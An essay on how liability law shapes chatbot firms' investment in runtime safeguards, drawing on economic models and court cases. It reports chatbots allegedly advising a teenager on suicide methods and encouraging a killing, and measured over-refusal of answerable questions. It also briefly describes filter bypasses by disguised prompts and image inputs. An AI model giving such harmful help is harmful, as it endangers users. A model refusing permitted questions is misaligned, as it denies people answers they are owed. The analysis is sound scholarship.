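# How liability for chatbot statements shapes firms' investment in runtime safeguards

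## Chatbots, runtime safeguards and the kinds of legal claim

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most new ones run on a large language model, software that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Shops, banks and airlines use chatbots for customer service, and many people talk directly to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Some replies are false, and lawsuits now before American courts allege that others have contributed to suicides and killings. Liability law determines who bears the loss in such cases: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offered the chatbot to users (sometimes the same company), the user, or nobody.

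Firms can lower the risk with runtime safeguards, measures that work while the chatbot is in use, such as a filter on its replies or a handover to a person. Safeguards cost money, but a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to buy more of them. It also has a reason to choose the ones that look best in court, which may do little for users.

### One question, from the chat window to the log

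Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot whether they can return a sofa bought in the sale. The shop treats sale purchases as final, but the chatbot replies that returns are free for 30 days. The customer buys the sofa, and the shop later refuses a refund.

The question first went to software that the shop, as deployer, had built or bought, which added the shop's standing instructions and searched its approved help articles. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a production system in which the search matches articles by both keyword and meaning, and another model then re-ranks the results. Based on the articles, permitted customer data and fixed business rules, the system answers, asks a clarifying question, or hands the conversation over to a person.

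If the action is to answer, the language model writes the reply. The developer's choices matter here because it trained the model and may run its own filters on the traffic. The deployer usually rents the model. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through Microsoft's cloud, while LinkedIn controlled the instructions, the documents and the fallback to human staff. A last filter may check the draft before it appears on screen. The user controls only the wording of the question and what to do with the answer.

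The sofa error therefore has several possible causes. The shop may have left an old returns article in its search index, the model may have failed to use the right article, or the customer may have left out the word "sale". Often the only way to tell is to check the logs, if the deployer kept enough of them. LinkedIn's system tags each document with product, language and date so that an engineer or a lawyer can reconstruct what material the chatbot was given.

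### The main safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Main cost | What a court can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Over-reliance, if the user reads it | Almost nothing | The words on the screen |
| Retrieval from approved documents | Invented or outdated facts | Upkeep of documents, some delay, more "I don't know" | Citations and document versions |
| Output classifier | Replies in a forbidden category | Computing, delay, wrongly blocked replies | Scores and verdicts, if logged |
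| Name filter | Statements about a listed person | Cheap, but blocks true statements and namesakes | The list, and the date the name went on it |
| Crisis protocol | No response to signs of self-harm | Clinical advice, staff, needless interruptions | A written policy and the transcript |
| Age check | Adult treatment of a minor | Privacy, adults stuck in teen mode | Sign-up and verification records |
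| Session limit | Harm that builds up over hours | Lost use, interrupted harmless work | Timestamps |
| Human handover | Questions the system cannot settle | Wages and waiting time | A transfer record, or none |

The cheapest safeguards are also the crudest. A disclaimer does not correct a false reply. A name filter matches strings of letters, so it blocks an accurate biography along with a false accusation, and it misses anyone the chatbot describes without naming. A session limit restricts how long a user can chat, regardless of what is discussed.

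Retrieval is the obvious remedy for the sofa error, but its reported error rates differ by a factor of more than two hundred. On 100 replayed support conversations, Wang and colleagues found that 5.3% of replies from a plain retrieval system contained a claim that the retrieved articles did not support. Adding constraints that made the system favor retrieved text over what the model had learned in training cut the rate to below 0.1%. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) report on a Korean financial chatbot that also used retrieval. Human assessors checked 2,265 of its answers in a field test and flagged 960 as errors of some kind. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, meaning replies that the documents did not support or that refused a question the documents could answer. Applying that proportion to all 960 flagged answers gives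 an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across all the answers checked.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two systems, because another language model graded LinkedIn's small curated sample, whereas people graded the Korean one, and the Korean errors included cases where the chatbot mishandled attempts to trick it. But a firm in LinkedIn's position could truthfully report "under 0.1%" in a court filing, and a judge would learn little from it about live traffic.

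What a chatbot does when its documents hold no answer depends largely on what the deployer wants. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial retrieval products by planting such questions, and the share that a system answered anyway ranged from 0 to 98%, depending on its policy. One product, built on Google's Gemini, declined only 4 of 3,000 questions. Systems can also refuse questions that their documents do answer. When Cho and colleagues gave two older models the same 404 test items, GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times and answered without evidence 14 times, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused 3 times and answered without evidence 44 times. A shop that fears lawsuits over false statements would prefer GPT-4o's pattern, but many of its customers would then not get answers that the shop had on file.

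A citation in a chatbot transcript shows that the search returned a document, but not that the document supports the reply. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports that 98% of the wrong answers from one product, CustomGPT.ai, cited sources.

The best cost figures for output classifiers, which are smaller models that score a conversation for forbidden content, come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

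Most of the saving comes from examining only some conversations closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs very little computation because it reuses the model's internal calculations. It passes only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. These filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not flag a wrong returns policy. Filters for a vaguer category, such as emotional dependence, may well block more replies wrongly.

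Delay also constrains runtime safeguards. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model asynchronously, alongside the conversation, to keep replies fast, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for this kind of screening. The check can then finish after the user has read the reply, but it still leaves a record. Some classifiers produce detailed records. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns the category of rule that a prompt triggered and a confidence score, so a deployer can send doubtful requests, such as those for regulated advice, to a human reviewer. In court, the firm can use such a log as evidence that it was monitoring conversations, and the claimant can use it to identify warnings that nobody acted on.

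Crisis protocols and age checks have drawn the most outside testing, with poor results. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports tests that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media ran before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. Clinical reviewers identified the prompts that called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards, though it more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The group is not a neutral tester, because it wants ChatGPT restricted to adults, but it was right to run many of the same tests before and after the change. *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports findings from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group. Parental alerts did not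 consistently pick up risky conversations, and harmful responses to teen accounts rose to 82% when the Centre's researchers disguised their prompts.

Teen protections don't help a teenager whom the system classifies as an adult. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it would estimate which accounts belong to minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that the company had about 100 million under-age users a week. Fowler's testers sent around 1,000 teen-like prompts from adult accounts over a week, some stating outright that the user was 13, and the system switched none of the accounts to teen mode. Adults misclassified as minors may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to leave teen mode, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature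 is misfiring*.

Human handover is the safeguard customers explicitly ask for. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), 87% said that firms using generative AI for service must offer access to a person. But firms mostly count a handover as a failure. The main result of LinkedIn's live trial was a rise from 33.7% to 42.7% in the share of product questions resolved without a person. That measure alone does not distinguish customers who got the right answer from those who believed a wrong one. The cost argument for avoiding handovers could also weaken. Gartner's forecast, which is a guess about a volatile market, is that by 2030 an AI-resolved query will cost more than $3, above the price of many offshore human agents.

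### What a claimant must prove

Tort law lets people who have suffered a wrong sue for compensation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that its old, general rules can deal with AI without new statutes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects firms that have taken specified steps. Developers who submit to certification by private bodies would gain protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

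Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that the failure caused a loss of a kind the law recognises. The firm's tests, its staffing, and the safeguards it considered and rejected are therefore central evidence. Strict liability does not depend on care, so a diligent firm can still lose. In product cases, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Whether claimants can bring such cases over chatbots is contested, because courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, as Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

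The claimant has to prove causation under both rules. California courts look for conduct that was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Causation is easy to prove in the sofa case, because the customer asked, read the answer and paid. It is much harder to prove after a suicide, because the defence can point to illness, family trouble or other sources of the same information. The family will rely on the transcript.

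Damages are the money a court awards for financial loss and, in injury cases, for suffering or bereavement. American courts can add punitive damages for especially blameworthy conduct. The sofa customer's damages are roughly the price of a sofa, which is less than a lawyer would charge for the first week of work.

### The stages of a US lawsuit

A case opens with a complaint, which sets out the claimant's allegations. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (in California state courts, a demurrer). The judge assumes for the moment that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a valid legal claim. If they would, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents. For a chatbot firm, these can include conversation logs, safety tests and internal messages about a product launch. Either side may then ask for summary judgment,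 which ends all or part of the case if the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. What remains goes to trial, and then perhaps to appeal. The parties can settle at any point, and most civil cases never reach a verdict.

A claim that survives a motion to dismiss has not established liability, because the evidence is still untested and the firm has not yet had to present its own. The *Garcia* case, over a Florida teenager's death after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, reached this point in 2025, and news reports sometimes treated the ruling as a verdict. Such a ruling still affects the firm's budget, because discovery is expensive and can reveal damaging information about the firm, which makes the claim worth more in a settlement.

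### Four victims, four kinds of claim

A customer who loses money by relying on a chatbot's false statement usually claims negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires attribution, which means legally treating the chatbot's words as the firm's own. Air Canada lost a small case of this type in 2024. The defendant is normally the firm that deploys the chatbot, which also controls the documents the chatbot draws on and the handover to human staff.

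If a chatbot invents a crime or scandal about someone, that person can sue for defamation, which is a false statement to another person that damages the claimant's reputation. The claimant may never have used the chatbot, in which case they would not have seen any disclaimer or be bound by the terms of service.

Another group of claims concerns physical or mental harm to users. Families have sued for product liability as well as negligence, arguing that the chatbot had a design defect (it was unreasonably dangerous as built) or that the company failed to warn of a known risk. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide and offered to help draft his note. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was twenty-three, brought a similar suit in November 2025. Crisis protocols, age checks and session limits are relevant to these claims.

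The last kind of victim is someone a user attacks. Ayanian cites a December 2025 suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother and then himself. A person in the mother's position has no contract with the company and no chance to heed a warning, and another person's violent act comes between the chatbot's statements and the death. A safeguard that detects a dangerous user and brings in a person might have helped, but it requires the firm to monitor its users' conversations.

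### When a safeguard counts as meaningful

A safeguard is meaningful if it reduces measured harm, including harm nobody has sued over, because lawsuits are a poor sample of the damage. A thousand customers who each lose the price of a sofa may bring no case, while one death leads to a case that lasts for years. If a shop responds to a complaint by adding "answers may be inaccurate" under the chat window, its legal position may improve while just as many customers go on believing what the chatbot wrongly told them about returns. The disclaimer would then be symbolic compliance, a measure that shows diligence to courts or regulators without much reducing harm.

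Applying the test requires comparing outcomes with and without the safeguard on the same kind of traffic, and counting wrongly refused answers against it. A tally of blocked requests is not enough, since the underlying model may have refused many of them anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of the credit for refusals a guardrail deserves, reports an extreme case. Two text-only filters let through all 300 requests that arrived as images, both harmful and innocent, because the images never reached the filters. The same filters worked normally on typed text. A firm could have shown a court that it had installed either filter, even though the filter would have protected no one when requests arrived as images.

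## How expected damages turn into a safeguard budget

A company can estimate what its chatbot's mistakes will cost in court much as it estimates losses from fraud or refunds. It multiplies the number of harmful conversations by the chance that a victim gets paid and by the size of the payment. On liability grounds alone, a runtime safeguard is worth buying if it lowers that figure by more than it costs. Economists have studied this calculation for about half a century as it applies to drivers, railways and doctors. Their results help explain how a company can adopt both a serious crisis protocol and a disclaimer that helps nobody.

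### The barge case

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the afternoon before, and nobody was on board to see the leak. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless.

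In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty to take precautions depends on three quantities: the probability p that the barge breaks away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than p times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the probability, and he accepted that a bargee must go ashore sometimes. The court required only that the owner keep someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and it left the owner to bear part of the loss.

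The probability of harm from a chatbot varies with the user and the conversation. A teenager who has been writing about self-harm for three hours is more likely to be harmed than a shopper asking about sofas, so a deployer whose safeguards meet Hand's test for the shopper could still fail it for the teenager. The burden in the test includes both the vendor's charge for a filter and the loss to users when the filter blocks harmless replies they needed.

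### Strict liability and negligence in Shavell's model

Hand's test is a rule for judges. To predict what a profit-seeking firm will do, economists use a model that Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out. The firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society wants the lowest possible total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)·L. The firm cares about its own costs. If q is the chance that a harm leads to payment, it chooses x to minimise

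x + q·p(x)·L

Under strict liability with q = 1, the two sums are identical, so the firm picks the level of care that is best for society. It keeps spending on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm.

The first four columns below come from Shavell's example, in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The remaining columns give the firm's total cost under different rules, and the last one adds a case in which only half of the victims are paid.

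| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence | Firm's cost, strict liability, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 14 | 6 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society, although high care would prevent more accidents. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2. A court would reach the same answer if it applied Hand's test to each extra precaution in turn.

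Under negligence, a firm pays for accidents only if its care falls below the court's standard. If the court chooses moderate care, a firm that meets the standard pays 3 for precautions and nothing for the accidents that still happen. High care would cost it 6 and give it no further protection from liability. The firm therefore stops at the court's standard, wherever that is. In Shavell's model, firms don't buy even a cheap, effective device if everyone knows that courts will never fault a firm for lacking it.

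Strict liability and negligence lead firms to take the same care only if the court sets the negligence standard correctly. Under strict liability, a judge needs to know how large the loss was. Under negligence, the judge must also find out what the precautions cost and how well they work, which for chatbots means weighing error rates like LinkedIn's.

Under negligence, the product's price also leaves out the harm from accidents that happen despite reasonable care. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make, plus 2 for safety precautions, and still causes 3 of expected harm to strangers. It sells for 15 under strict liability but 12 under negligence, so under negligence a customer who values it at 13 buys it even though it costs society 15. A deployer with reasonable safeguards would have a similar reason to use chatbots for jobs that a person could do at lower total cost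 once the harm is included.

Liability would matter little if customers could see the risk. Shavell finds that perfectly informed customers would leave a careless firm even without liability, because they would add the expected harm to the price. But someone choosing between two shops doesn't know how often each shop's chatbot invents a returns policy, and a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal may not be a customer at all.

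Users can also take care, but under strict liability with full compensation, a customer has no reason to check a surprising answer before spending money based on it. In Shavell's model, a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims, restores that reason. Courts must then decide how much checking to expect from a customer who used the chatbot instead of reading the policy.

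### Raising damages when few victims are paid

In practice q is well below 1, because some victims never learn what caused their loss and others, like the sofa customer, have too little at stake to sue. In the last column of the table, where half the victims are paid, the strictly liable firm minimises its costs by taking no care.

The standard remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q. If each victim loses $10,000 and half of them recover damages, Shavell would have courts award $20,000 to each who recovers, so that the expected payment per victim is again $10,000. The 1/q in the award cancels the q in the firm's formula, so the firm again minimises x + p(x)·L.

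A low q weakens a clear negligence standard less. If half of the victims are paid, the firm in the table expects to spend 7.5 with no care and 3 with moderate care, so it still takes moderate care. It stops only when q falls below 20%, because its expected payments are then less than the cost of meeting the standard. So a court that specified exactly what a crisis protocol must contain could influence firms even if few families sued.

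American law has no general multiplier of this kind. The nearest equivalent is punitive damages, which Shavell notes courts do not award very often when the only harm is to property. Victims are probably least likely to be compensated for small financial losses from wrong answers, and those losses are also the least likely to lead to punitive damages.

Courts can also undervalue the loss itself. Shavell observes that awards for a child's death have often been small because the law counted mainly the parents' lost financial support, and he wonders whether toy manufacturers have enough reason to prevent fatal accidents. The same doubt applies to chatbots that teenagers use, although the awards available differ between states.

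### An illustrative budget

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A deployer's chatbot handles 10 million chats a year, and one chat in 100,000 causes a $2,000 loss. That makes 100 victims and $200,000 of harm a year. For $100,000 a year, the deployer can buy a checker that compares each reply with the source documents and prevents 80% of the losses.

The checker saves society $160,000, so it passes Hand's test comfortably. But if only 10% of victims recover their money, the firm expects to pay $20,000 a year, and the checker saves it $16,000 of that. The firm would buy the checker only if more than 62.5% of victims recovered their money.

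A $5,000 disclaimer that defeats half of the claims saves the firm $10,000, so the firm buys it. If customers ignore the disclaimer, they still lose $200,000 a year, and fewer of them get anything back. The disclaimer also makes the checker less attractive, because the checker would now save only 80% of a $10,000 bill, or $8,000. The firm's bill is the number of chats multiplied by p, q and L, so halving the share of victims who get paid saves it as much as halving the number of victims.

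The disclaimer would be worth its $5,000 cost to society if customers acted on it. Preventing just 2.5% of the losses would cover that cost, not counting the time customers spent checking.

Tenfold damages, the textbook remedy when 10% of victims recover, do not solve the problem while the disclaimer still works. The firm would now expect to pay $200,000 if it took no measures. Including the measures, its total cost would be $140,000 with the checker alone, $125,000 with both, and $105,000 with the disclaimer alone, so it would still buy only the disclaimer.

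The remedy works if courts give the disclaimer no effect, or if they double the multiplier for a firm whose disclaimer has halved its victims' chances of recovering damages. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, describe a similar rule, which divides the full harm by each defendant's own probability of having to pay. They think courts don't use it partly because the probability is hard to calculate.

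If there are also two injuries a year, each causing $10 million of harm with a 30% chance that the firm has to pay, the firm's expected bill for them is $6 million a year. A $500,000 crisis system that prevents 40% of the injuries cuts that bill by $2.4 million, so the firm buys it. The firm would still buy it if the chance of payment fell to 7%.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Saving to the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
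|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker against documents | $100,000 | $160,000 | $16,000 | No |
| Disclaimer that users ignore | $5,000 | None | $10,000 | Yes |
| Crisis system | $500,000 | $8 million | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Extra crisis staff | $1 million | $2 million | $600,000 | No |

The last row is another invented case, in which more staff would prevent a further 10% of the original injuries. Even for the gravest harms, the firm stops adding safeguards early, because with q at 30% it will not spend more than 30 cents to prevent a dollar of harm.

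Real budgets include items that the example omits. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that firms are indifferent to risk. In practice, defending a $2,000 claim can cost more than paying it, so the firm has a reason to prevent claims, either by making fewer errors or by persuading customers that they would lose. A risk-averse firm would also pay extra to avoid a $10 million judgment. Developers and competing deployers can shift these costs between them by contract, which changes whose budget has to cover the checker.

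### How scanner makers responded to a scandal

Safety features can also pay for themselves by attracting customers. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out that features differ in how much more customers will pay for them and in how well they protect a manufacturer in litigation. The checker in the example might be worth buying if shoppers noticed that the chatbot was usually right.

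The best-measured case of manufacturers responding to a safety scare involves medical scanners. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that, after changing a scanner's settings, it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans. Other overdoses came to light, and the *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years.

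Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used patents filed from 2005 to 2015 to test whether the industry changed direction. They compared eight patent categories for limiting radiation with 132 other categories for the same kinds of device, before and after the scandal. Patenting in the safety categories rose by about 110% relative to what the comparison predicted. Part of that gap could have come from firms moving engineers off other scanner projects, so they repeated the test against less closely related devices and still found increases of 36% to 87%. Applications to sell new radiation devices rose by about 30%, though this estimate is less certain. The growth was concentrated in products whose documents mentioned the dose.

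The manufacturers responded in two ways. They added dose displays, warnings and standard records, which needed little research, and the industry association published its first standard for dose checks in October 2010. They also introduced a different way of computing the image, which could reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known the method since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes per slice of the image, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower at first, and radiologists needed time to get used to the pictures. Between 2014 and 2017, 37.5% of applications for CT systems mentioned dose checks or efficiency, and 25% mentioned dose reduction.

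This is good evidence that a large rise in the expected cost of harm can redirect engineering work, and that warnings spread more widely than redesign. It is weaker evidence about liability because the liability rules did not change. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the devices, concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. The pressure came mainly from frightened patients and from hospitals, which wanted safer machines partly to avoid being sued themselves.

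Studies suggest that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo cite earlier work that found less patenting of medical devices in American states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. They also report that when suppliers of plastics for medical implants faced a sharp rise in liability risk, they restricted their supply, which badly hurt innovation in implants.

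A chatbot scandal could have a similar effect on business customers, who can test a product before they buy it. It would probably have less effect on the public. Hospitals can compare scanners by the radiation dose each machine displays, but there is no agreed unit for emotional dependence or the chance of a false answer. Chatbot developers can add the equivalent of a dose warning in a week, but they may not have a technique, already developed but unused, that removes 90% of the harm.

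### Firms too poor to pay

The crisis system in the example was worth buying because the firm could pay a $10 million judgment. In a 1986 article, Shavell analysed what happens when a firm can't pay, which he calls the judgment-proof problem. A firm that might cause more harm than its assets could cover treats any loss larger than those assets as if it equalled them, since it can't lose more than it has.

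If the deployer were a start-up worth $1 million, its expected payments for the two injuries would be at most $600,000 a year. The crisis system would save it at most $240,000 but cost $500,000, so the start-up wouldn't buy it, though it might still buy the disclaimer. Shavell expects the problem to be worst for precautions that matter only in extreme accidents, such as an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Multiplying damages doesn't help, because the firm couldn't pay the original award.

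For ordinary injuries, a small companion app is far more likely than Google to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that even the largest AI developers are partly judgment-proof against catastrophes. Trout proposes strict liability up to a cap, with compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's, so that insurers have a financial reason to inspect developers. Trout concedes that insurers' usual tools, such as pricing by risk, would not produce the best level of care by themselves.

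Shavell's other remedies include minimum asset requirements, direct regulation and making a wealthier party liable for harm the poorer one causes. The last remedy works only if the wealthier party can control the risk. A developer that supplies the model to a companion app could require a crisis protocol, but it could also stop selling to risky customers, as the plastics suppliers did.

### When firms can't predict the standard

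Unlike the firms in Shavell's basic model, chatbot firms don't know exactly how much care a court will require. Calfee and Craswell analysed what happens when a firm must choose its behaviour before learning the standard, and published a later version of their analysis in 1986.

Write r for the amount of risk the firm takes, B(r) for its benefit from taking it, L(r) for the expected harm, and F(r) for the probability that a court finds the firm liable. The firm maximises B(r) − F(r)·L(r). At the level of risk that is best for society, the firm's gain from taking slightly more is

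[1 − F(r)]·L′(r) − F′(r)·L(r)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability grow as the firm takes more risk. The first term is the extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for, and it encourages carelessness. The second is the added chance of having to pay the entire bill, and it encourages excessive caution. Either can be larger. All else being equal, caution wins if the bill is big enough.

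In Shavell's numerical example, no care, moderate care and high care cost a firm 0, 3 and 5, and moderate care is best for society. The court misjudges the firm's care by one level 33% of the time in either direction, and by two levels 5% of the time. Including expected payments, the firm's total cost is 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. It chooses high care because spending 2 more than moderate care requires lowers its risk of being wrongly held liable.

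This suggests that firms will take too little care over chatbots' small financial errors and too much over suicide, at least in the forms of care they can prove. A better checker barely changes the already small chance that a firm will have to pay for a wrong returns policy, whereas each additional precaution against a death may help it avoid a very large bill. The firm could therefore show a crisis message at any mention of sadness, or refuse to discuss a novel in which a character kills herself.

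Uncertainty also undermines the 1/q multiplier. Calfee and Craswell show that the multiplier gives the right result if a negligent firm pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. Courts often make such a firm pay for the whole accident, in which case the best multiplier is always smaller than 1/q and sometimes less than 1. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, likewise finds that dividing harm by the probability of punishment is not generally the best rule for setting penalties.

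These results assume that the firm can estimate how likely a court is to rule one way or another. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, doubt that it can when an AI system causes a kind of harm that nobody could foresee. They propose guarantee funds, paid for at least partly by the industry, for victims whose lawsuits would be hopeless or too expensive. Such a fund could compensate victims, but it would give a firm little reason to buy a checker unless the firm's contributions rose with its own record of harm.

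Defensive medicine, the extra treatment that doctors give because they fear lawsuits, offers a test of overcaution. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies the American military's health system, where active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment at military hospitals. Their family members can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and every patient can sue over treatment in civilian ones. The paper compares these groups and also uses closures of base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

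Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. That fits Shavell's prediction that a doctor who fears a mistaken verdict will order a redundant test that leaves a record, such as an electrocardiogram. But in the same military setting, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* found that immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment in childbirth, so fear of a lawsuit can evidently restrain doctors as well as drive them to do more.

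Liability should push chatbot firms towards refusing, because an unanswered question almost never leads to a lawsuit. The shop that would prefer GPT-4o's pattern of errors is one example. But the size of the hospital effect is a poor guide to the size of the effect on chatbots. Doctors already work under licensing rules and settled professional standards, which may be why the extra care prompted by liability did so little for patients. Chatbot firms started with much less in place, so their first few precautions could do far more good than a doctor's last few tests. A chatbot firm also sets one threshold for millions of users, so an overcautious choice affects all of them.

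### Care that a court can't see

Under negligence, a firm or driver has a reason to improve only the kinds of care that form part of the court's standard. Shavell illustrates this weakness with a driver whose safety depends on speed, which courts can establish, and on how often the driver looks in the mirror, which they can't. Strict liability doesn't have this weakness, because damages depend on the accidents themselves, and checking the mirror often reduces accidents even if no one can prove the driver did it.

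Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a related problem in employment. If a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a larger bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, paying teachers by test scores may raise scores but reduce the teaching of what the tests leave out. The employer can sometimes do better with a flat wage.

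This result is more worrying than Shavell's because it implies that larger damages can worsen the kind of care a jury can't see. A safety team has limited hours. It can spend them on a written crisis policy, a hotline message and a log of classifier scores, all of which a lawyer can show to a jury. Or it can spend them investigating why the model becomes more agreeable in the fourth hour of a conversation, which may produce only a harder-to-explain model and some embarrassing internal messages. If larger damages increase only the value of the first kind of work, the second kind loses staff. A bigger budget could still leave room for both, so the prediction depends on how scarce qualified engineers are.

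Research on corporate compliance suggests that courts reward visible compliance measures. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that American law reduced companies' liability if they had internal compliance programmes, although there was little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct. Her article was a legal argument based on other people's studies, so it makes the pattern plausible but doesn't measure how common it is.

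In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) coded about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 for how judges treated anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and similar arrangements. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of such arrangements as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. The study shows that a company could benefit in court from having a procedure whose effect nobody had examined, but it doesn't show how many of the arrangements were ineffective, because it did not measure discrimination inside the companies.

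A chatbot firm might expect the same credit as the employers for an age check or a page of safety principles. But it is at a disadvantage because a chatbot's words may survive in full, unlike a manager's remark in a corridor, and a claimant's expert can often put the same prompts to the product again. A transcript in which the hotline message appears and the chatbot then carries on discussing methods gives a judge direct evidence that the message failed in that conversation. Usually only the firm can count how often the message fails across ten million other conversations, and a high failure count may later reach the claimant in discovery.

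## False statements to customers: misrepresentation and agency

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's answer usually has a small loss and good evidence, since a screenshot preserves the exact words. It is harder to show that the firm is responsible for those words and, under most rules, that it was careless. Few courts have ruled on either point. The main decisions come from a small-claims tribunal in Canada, an internet court in China and a higher regional court in Germany, and they differ on how much care a firm owes and how far a warning protects it.

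### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply also linked to a page on the same website with the correct rule, which was that Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare, applied for the discount, and argued with the airline by email until February 2023. An employee then conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

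The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), ordering the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

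The duty of care arose from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer, and the chatbot's reply was false because it contradicted the airline's own policy. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was or how its staff had tested it. It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and, for much the same reason, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot.

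The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price. Air Canada could easily have proved the discounted fare but produced no evidence of it, so the tribunal used the figure of about $380 per flight that an employee had quoted to Moffatt by phone. The damages are the difference between the full and discounted fares after taxes and charges. On the tribunal's own figures, that difference was $670.88, but two addition errors reduced the award by $20.

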